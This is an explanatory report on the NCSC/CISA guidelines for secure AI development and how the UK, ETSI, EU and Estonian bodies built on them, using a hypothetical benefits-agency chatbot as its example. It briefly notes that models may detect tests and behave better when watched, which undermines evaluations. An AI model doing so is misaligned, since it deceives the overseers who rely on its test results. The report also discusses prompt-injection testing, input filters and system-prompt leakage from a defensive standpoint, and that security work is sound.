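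A matching hash shows that the file is the one the developer signed. As with hashes of training data, it cannot show that the contents are safe, because the developer may have trained the model on poisoned data before signing it. The hashes will also match if a thief signed the file with the developer's stolen key.

Compressed models are another gap. Many people run a smaller, "quantised" copy of a model, often made by a third party, and its hash differs from the original's even if nobody has tampered with it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of such copies. None came with enough information for an outsider to recreate the file exactly and so confirm that it came from the signed original. The problem looks fixable, since Liu and Tsai recreated seven of eight files bit for bit after supplying the missing details for four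 of the collections.

The most common failure is probably that nobody checks a model's signature. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), enforcing the check at download is still manual. The agency should set its software to refuse any model without a valid signature. An assessor can test this by changing one byte in a copy of a signed model and trying to load it.

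None of this helps with the vendor's model, because the agency never receives its file. Sharif's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force lists the known risk of vendors switching to a weaker model without telling customers. The agency can detect such a switch only from the model's answers.

### Incidents

NCSC and CISA treat incidents as inevitable. Under the eleventh guideline, providers plan for different scenarios, train the people who will respond and keep offline backups of critical resources. They also give customers good audit logs at no extra charge. The agency should write this requirement into its vendor's contract before it needs the logs.

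The assistant could give 300 citizens the wrong deadline for an appeal while running normally, and restarting it would not correct the error. Most incident plans assume that something has stopped working. The plan for the assistant therefore has to name the person who may switch it off on a Saturday night, and explain how staff will find the citizens who received the wrong date. The NSA adds a way to block a suspected user at once or cut all incoming connections. ETSI requires organisations to test the plan. The best evidence of a test is an exercise report that gives times, such as an alert at 10.00, the assistant off by 10.12, and a list of affected citizens by 15.00.

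### What testing before release can show

The twelfth guideline says providers should release a system only after "appropriate and effective" security evaluation and should tell users about its known limitations. The evaluation can include red teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would. ETSI recommends independent testers.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks prove much less. Suppose testers attempt prompt injection 300 times and fail every time. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, this would happen about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the agency can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But that holds only for attacks like those tested, and a real attacker will keep changing the wording until something works.

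Models also sometimes write in their reasoning that they might be undergoing a test. This may not change their behavior, but if a model behaves better whenever it detects a likely test, its good results are weak evidence of how it will behave with the public. ETSI's standard requires testing but does not address this problem.

Some tests give the same result whether or not the model detects that it is being tested. One example is checking that the archive's server blocks access to another citizen's file. The agency should base its decision to launch mainly on checks of this kind, and use tests of the model's behaviour to look for faults. It could then open the assistant to 500 citizens before the other 199,500. An assessor should want to see which attacks succeeded and what the agency did about them. A report with no successful attacks would make testers who only copy others look good and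 give the agency almost no information.

### Safe settings

In the thirteenth guideline, NCSC and CISA say the most secure setting should ideally be the only option. If users need a choice, the default should be secure. Providers should also tell users which parts of security are the users' responsibility and where their data goes.

To meet the second demand, the agency could state in two sentences above the question box that an outside company processes the question and that staff may read it. Twelve pages of terms would also meet the demand, but few users would read them. An assessor can check the default settings by opening a new account and seeing what the assistant can do without changing any settings. To test the notice, the assessor could ask five citizens what happens to their questions.

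### Monitoring behaviour

Under the fourteenth guideline, the first of four on operation, providers measure a system's outputs so that they notice sudden and gradual changes, whether caused by an intruder or by "natural data drift". Drift means that the world has changed since the model was trained. For example, when parliament changes a benefit, citizens start to ask about rules that the model has never seen.

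The agency could put the same 50 questions to the assistant every morning and count the correct answers. It should compare each score with both the previous day's score and the score at launch. A decline of half a percentage point a week would never trigger an alarm based on daily changes, but it adds up to 26 points in a year. The daily questions might also reveal that the vendor had changed the model without announcing it. The agency's evidence of this monitoring would be the launch score, a chart of the scores since then, and a note on what staff found each time the score changed.

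### Monitoring inputs: 119 alerts a day

Under the fifteenth guideline, providers log and monitor what users send and may try to detect hostile inputs automatically. NCSC and CISA do not mention how much work the resulting alerts create.

Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 prompts a day, of which 20 are hostile. A filter catches 95 per cent of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It raises 19 real alerts (20 × 0.95) and about 100 false ones (9,980 × 0.01). Only about one alert in six is real, because harmless prompts outnumber hostile ones by 499 to 1.

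If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the agency needs about 20 hours of work a day, or nearly three people reviewing alerts full time every day, including weekends. It could adjust the filter instead. The table compares the original setting with two hypothetical alternatives.

| Filter setting | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Hostile prompts missed a day | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
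| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 20 | 499 | 0.2 | 86 hours |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 19 | 100 | 1 | 20 hours |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 16 | 10 | 4 | 4 hours |

The right setting depends on how much harm a missed injection can do. The archive's server gives the assistant only the logged-in citizen's file, so a missed injection exposes one file at most, and the agency can reasonably choose the setting in the last row. If the assistant had a master account for all 200,000 files, four misses a day would be intolerable, and the agency would need the setting in the first row, which requires about a dozen reviewers. Least privilege therefore reduces the number of reviewers needed as well as the data at risk.

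Blocking flagged prompts automatically would remove the review work, but at the filter's original setting it would reject about 100 harmless questions a day. Blocking only the prompts that the filter scores as most dangerous makes more sense.

The most likely failure is that reviewers tire of false alerts and start closing them unread. The original filter raises 100 alerts even on a day without an attack. The agency can plant a few harmless test attacks each week and record how many the filter flags and how many the reviewers recognise. The results would give an assessor good evidence and show the agency whether the 95 per cent figure is true.

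### Logging prompts and protecting data

Under the guidelines, logging should be "in line with privacy and data protection requirements", but they give no further detail. Those requirements conflict with the needs of investigators, who want complete logs that go back a long way because an attack may come to light only months later. People asking about benefits write about illness, debt and divorce, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows the agency to collect only the personal data it needs and requires it to delete the data when it no longer needs it.

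The NSA recommends logging inputs, outputs and intermediate states, and keeping backups that nobody can alter. This worsens the conflict between logging and deletion, because nobody can delete a citizen's question from such a backup. One solution is to encrypt each day's log with its own key and destroy the key when the retention period ends, so that the backup stays intact but nobody can read that log.

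The agency might keep full conversations for 30 days and flagged ones until it has closed the investigation. For a year, it could keep a record of the time, the filter's score and the functions the assistant used, but not the text. The 30-day limit is a judgement, and an attack discovered on day 40 would be harder to reconstruct. The agency should record why it chose that period and find out how long the vendor keeps its own copy. An assessor can then check that conversations are deleted on time by searching for a test question that should have expired.

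### Updating and retesting

Under the sixteenth guideline, providers should make automatic updates the default, because unpatched software is an easy target. However, they should treat a major update like a new version, because a change to the data, model or prompts can change how the system behaves. The NSA wants a full evaluation before an updated model goes back into service. ETSI requires operators to tell users before updating a model.

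The agency can install patches for the operating system and ordinary software automatically after a short automated check, but it should keep the model, the system prompt and any training data on a fixed version until it has tested the next one. For the vendor's model, the agency needs an API that lets customers choose a version, and preview access to new versions. NCSC and CISA recommend that vendors provide both.

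If a new version fixes a weakness that attackers already use, each day of testing leaves citizens exposed. The agency should therefore have a shorter emergency test ready, and be able to return to the old version within minutes if the new one malfunctions. Nobody has defined a "major" update, and vendors have an interest in calling their changes minor, so retesting after every change of model is safer. The test results should be dated before the switch to the new version, because a later date would mean that the agency used the update on citizens before testing it.

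### Sharing lessons

Under the last guideline, providers share what they learn with industry, academia and governments, allow security researchers to look for weaknesses, and publish bulletins where necessary. The September accusations illustrate the need for sharing, since each American company could see only the requests that reached its own models, while the alleged distillers spread their requests across several providers and resellers.

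A more mundane danger for the benefits agency is that a student discovers the assistant will reveal part of its system prompt but doesn't report it, because they can't find an address to write to and fear prosecution. ETSI requires a clear, public policy on reporting vulnerabilities. In its policy, the agency should promise not to take legal action against anyone who follows the rules, and state how soon it will reply. An assessor can send a test report and time the reply, then ask to see a real report that led to a fix and a warning to other agencies with similar assistants.

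## How the guidelines were received and used, in Estonia and abroad

On 27 November 2023, the NCSC announced the guidelines as the first of their kind to be agreed globally. This description is fair if it refers only to documents devoted to the security of AI systems. Four weeks earlier, the G7 countries had agreed a broader code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that included security controls.

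In December 2023 the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the guidelines place responsibility mainly on developers, and advised them to compare their practices with the text even though it is not binding. Many American laws require companies to take "reasonable" or "appropriate" security measures, and it was largely unclear what that meant for AI. The firm said a regulator could use the guidelines to decide, but cited no case in which one had. For example, if a company lost customers' data because it had opened a model file without scanning it, the regulator could point out that 23 government bodies had advised scanning.

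The guidelines can be criticised for being voluntary and for mostly repeating familiar advice. Reuters reporters Satter and Bartz described the recommendations as mostly general. Some of the repetition was deliberate, because NCSC and CISA meant providers to use the text alongside existing British and American guidance on secure software. Much of the advice on suppliers, incidents, updates and technical debt would apply equally to ordinary software, such as a payroll system. The advice on poisoned data, model files and hostile prompts is specific to AI, and a developer who knew only the older guidance could easily have missed those dangers.

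A defender of the guidelines can reply that they gave 18 countries a common starting point that standards bodies and legislators could build on. By late 2026, standards bodies had done so, but it was much less clear that legislators had.

### The British code of practice

The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, which opened in May 2024, included a draft code of practice based on the guidelines. The government published the final version, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, on 31 January 2025. Its introduction also describes the code as building on the guidelines, and gives the number of international partners as 19, which matches neither the number of bodies nor the number of countries on the list.

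The code has 13 principles, and officials cite the guidelines as a source for seven. The principles on updates and monitoring also closely follow NCSC and CISA's advice, including on preview access for customers, although officials do not cite the guidelines there. The principle on human oversight seems to come from elsewhere, since its listed sources are OWASP, MITRE, Microsoft and Germany's federal information security office.

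The code is also voluntary, but officials wrote it in the "shall" and "should" form that ETSI later kept. The code is more precise than the guidelines on several points.

| Topic | Guidelines, 2023 | UK code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The provider | Mainly developers, system operators and data custodians, with most principles naming those responsible |
| Public training data | Check it, clean it and document its sources | Document how it was obtained and used. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection |
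| Weak components | Be ready to switch supplier, or follow the existing risk policy | Justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add controls and show users the documentation |
| Testing | Evaluate the system before release | The operator also tests before deployment, and repeats evaluations on any released model it plans to use |
| Retirement | Plan for it as part of managing technical debt | Involve the data custodian and securely delete data and configuration details |

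The division into roles helps providers in the middle of a supply chain, who know little about the models they buy. Under the code, a developer that finds a threat it cannot resolve shall tell the system operator, which shall tell the users. In the benefits example, the vendor would have to tell the agency about a known weakness to prompt injection, and the agency would have to tell citizens. The agency should also make sure that its vendor follows the code, which gives it a reason to put these duties in the contract, since the vendor can otherwise withhold the information.

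Some of the old vagueness remains, because operators choose their controls according to cost and their own tolerance for risk.

The government reported that 80 per cent of respondents to its consultation endorsed the plan, and that support for each principle ranged from 83 to 90 per cent. These figures measure approval among people who chose to respond, and these respondents could easily support a principle that they might never apply.

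### From the code to a European standard

The British government had always intended to take its code to an international standards body. In April 2025 ETSI (2025) announced a technical specification with the same 13 principles, divided into 72 items that an organisation can track. On 8 December 2025 ETSI adopted the text as a full European standard, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025). Several of the checks for the benefits assistant came from this standard's requirements. ETSI kept nearly all of the British wording and still cites the guidelines under the same seven principles.

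In *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the trade association techUK also names the guidelines and the code as the standard's two foundations. In January 2026 it reported that ETSI was still developing a conformity assessment, which would set out how to check an organisation against the standard. This would fill one of the largest gaps in the guidelines. techUK also reported that the British government was trying to raise awareness of the standard and broaden its adoption.

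The standard also brought the guidelines' content to Estonia. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards. Estonia's body, EVS, adopted it almost at once. Its catalogue entry, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists the text as valid as an Estonian standard since 31 December 2025. This is the clearest documented route from the guidelines into Estonian practice. The content came through London and ETSI's headquarters in France, and could have done so even if RIA had never signed the guidelines.

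### What the EU AI Act requires

The guidelines, the British code and the ETSI standard are voluntary for an Estonian provider, but the EU's AI Act is binding. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security throughout their life. Where appropriate, they must be protected against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs crafted to mislead the model, and attacks on confidentiality.

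The EU AI Act's rules against data poisoning and misleading inputs overlap heavily with the guidelines but did not originate in them. The European Commission proposed these rules in April 2021, more than two years before NCSC and CISA published anything together on the subject. The Act is therefore poor evidence that legislators built on the guidelines.

Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted on an amendment to simplify the Act. The amendment, which is the subject of the Council of the EU's *Ettepanek EUROOPA PARLAMENDI JA NÕUKOGU MÄÄRUS* (2026), postpones the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

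Article 15 would probably not apply to the benefits assistant as long as it only answers questions, though the agency would have to make sure citizens know they are dealing with a machine. If the agency let the assistant assess who is eligible for a benefit, the assistant would fall into one of the Act's high-risk categories. A small extension of a chatbot's job can greatly change the agency's legal duties, which is another reason to repeat the threat model whenever the assistant gains a function.

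The vendor may have duties of its own. Since 2 August 2025, companies that make general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones, have had to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

"Appropriate" and "adequate" are as vague in a law as in voluntary advice, so providers will look to standards for details. EVS links the ETSI standard to no EU directive or regulation. A provider that follows the standard will have useful evidence of good practice, but a regulator may not accept this as proof of compliance with the Act.

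### Cybernetica's study for RIA

RIA and Cybernetica published their study of AI risks on 27 May 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Estonia*. The study, titled *Risks and controls for artificial intelligence and machine learning systems* in English, combines a risk analysis with an overview of AI law in 2024, including EU proposals, and a guide that takes companies through the stages of introducing AI. A worksheet helps companies work out their system's distribution model, assess the risks and find suitable ways to reduce them.

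The worksheet is arguably more useful to a small company than the NCSC and CISA guideline on threat modelling, which prescribes no method. In *AI is a powerful amplifier of skills*, Cybernetica calls the method easy to use, but it is not a neutral judge because the method is its own.

The study also has a wider scope than the guidelines. Dan Bogdanov, who co-wrote it, told Cybernetica that AI security includes considering discrimination and the ecological footprint of computing power, as well as keeping strangers and competitors away from data. NCSC and CISA concentrate on security in the narrower sense.

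The study was already under way when the guidelines came out, so they cannot have prompted it. They could have influenced the text, which Cybernetica finished in early 2024, but the company's announcement does not mention them.

### AI in Estonia's mandatory security standard

RIA's strongest instrument is E-ITS, Estonia's mandatory security standard, which has a module on AI. According to the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025), this module, APP.EE.2 "Artificial Intelligence Systems", contains 22 measures, including ones for planning, checking models and their inputs and outputs, handling incidents, and protecting confidential data.

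Most of these topics also appear in the guidelines, but any competent list of AI security measures would include them, so the overlap does not show that RIA copied the guidelines. The module also sets out who is responsible within the organisation, which NCSC and CISA left open. The IT department has the main responsibility, while management, the security and data protection officers, the compliance manager and developers also have duties.

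The Estonian government has since proposed making the whole standard less detailed. *Justiits- ja digiministri määruse „Eesti infoturbestandard“ eelnõu seletuskiri* (2026), a memorandum of 21 May from the Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, explains the draft, which the ministry planned to bring into force on 1 August 2026. The ministry says that some requirements go out of date faster than it can enact them. The record supports this complaint, since ministers adopted the present regulation in December 2022 and had amended it only twice by September 2025, according to the state gazette text, Riigi Teataja's *Eesti infoturbestandard* (2022).

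Under the draft, each organisation would choose its own scale for rating risks and write its own measures, using a much shorter catalogue as a starting point. An organisation could leave out a measure if it documented why the remaining risk was acceptable. RIA could publish the details on its website, where it could change them quickly but they would have no legal force. The memorandum does not treat AI separately, so the future of the 22 measures depends on the new catalogue.

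British officials turned loose descriptions into requirements, while Estonian officials want to loosen the detailed requirements they already have. Estonia's approach suits AI in one respect, because a measure written for the chatbots of 2023 may be useless for the agents of 2026. It is harder, though, for a small agency with no security specialist, which may prefer 22 fixed measures to writing its own plan. External auditors would still check the agency's work, but largely against the plan it had written.

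The draft would bring E-ITS closer to the guidelines by stating more clearly that organisations must assess their dependence on outside suppliers. The benefits agency could ask its vendor for a security certificate or the results of a self-assessment. If the vendor's answers were unclear, the agency should consider replacing it or using its service for fewer tasks.

### What Estonian public bodies were doing

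The National Audit Office of Estonia sent a questionnaire to 58 public bodies and received 48 replies. Several questions covered the same topics as the guidelines, but the office did not ask about the guidelines themselves. It finished its work in December 2024 and published it in May 2025, so the figures are now two years old.

A government list included more than 130 public-sector AI projects, but officials had not updated it for two or three years, and specialists doubted that some of the entries were AI. In the survey, 20 organisations said they had created AI systems, and fewer than 30 of these systems were in active use. The most common was RIA's Bürokratt, which ten organisations used. The state had spent more than €6 million on it. RIA had also released a free anonymiser, the kind of tool the benefits agency needs to remove names from questions.

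The answers on security were mixed. Twenty-nine of the 48 organisations had assessed the risks of AI, about 22 of them with a separate risk analysis. The organisations that had built AI systems mostly checked them afterwards. Eighteen gathered feedback from users and 17 had a person look at the results, but only six used independent testing and four held regular audits. NCSC and CISA want systems evaluated before release, and most of these organisations fell short of that standard.

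The larger problem may be how organisations use AI tools, which is outside the guidelines' main scope. Forty-one organisations used ready-made foreign AI tools, and 35 were using or had used ChatGPT. Thirty-three had no internal rules for using such tools correctly and securely. NCSC and CISA wrote the guidelines mainly for companies that provide AI systems, but securing a chatbot does not stop an official from pasting a citizen's medical file into it. An internal rule might prevent this, as might a tool that removes personal data before the text is sent.

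The auditors knew of no major security incident involving AI in Estonia, so a fall in incidents could not be used to judge whether the guidelines, E-ITS or the Cybernetica study had worked. Organisations that check their systems mainly through user feedback may also miss an attack that leaves users satisfied.

### AI assistants and the 2026 resilience paper

RIA has continued to work on AI security since 2023. It publishes a weekly round-up of AI security news and leads an innovation project called Aruait, or "Reason Reserve", which is meant to produce the rules and technical solutions that Estonia's public sector needs to use autonomous AI assistants securely. RIA's public description of the project does not link it to the guidelines, which offer little on such assistants beyond a call for "appropriate restrictions". If Aruait succeeds, Estonian agencies should have more specific guidance.

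Estonia did not take part in the NSA's guidance of 2024 and 2025, but this is weak evidence of a lack of interest at RIA, because all the agencies behind those two documents came from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which does not include Estonia.

In June 2026, Joonas Heiter, the head of RIA, and nine co-authors from government, business and academia set out a national strategy in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg et al., 2026). The paper is mostly about attackers who use AI, rather than attacks on AI systems. It reports that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation fell from about two months in 2018–19 to five days by 2023. At that speed, if the benefits agency takes a week to test a security fix, attackers may well exploit the flaw first.

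Raieste and colleagues also want more compulsion than NCSC and CISA could impose. One of their six policies is a security baseline that every regulated organisation must meet, with stricter rules for essential systems. The regulator could suspend an unsafe service or force it into a fallback mode. It could, for example, make the benefits agency switch off an assistant that is leaking citizens' files, which nobody can do under the guidelines. The policy would be compatible with a shorter E-ITS if RIA enforced the results it wants and let organisations choose the method.
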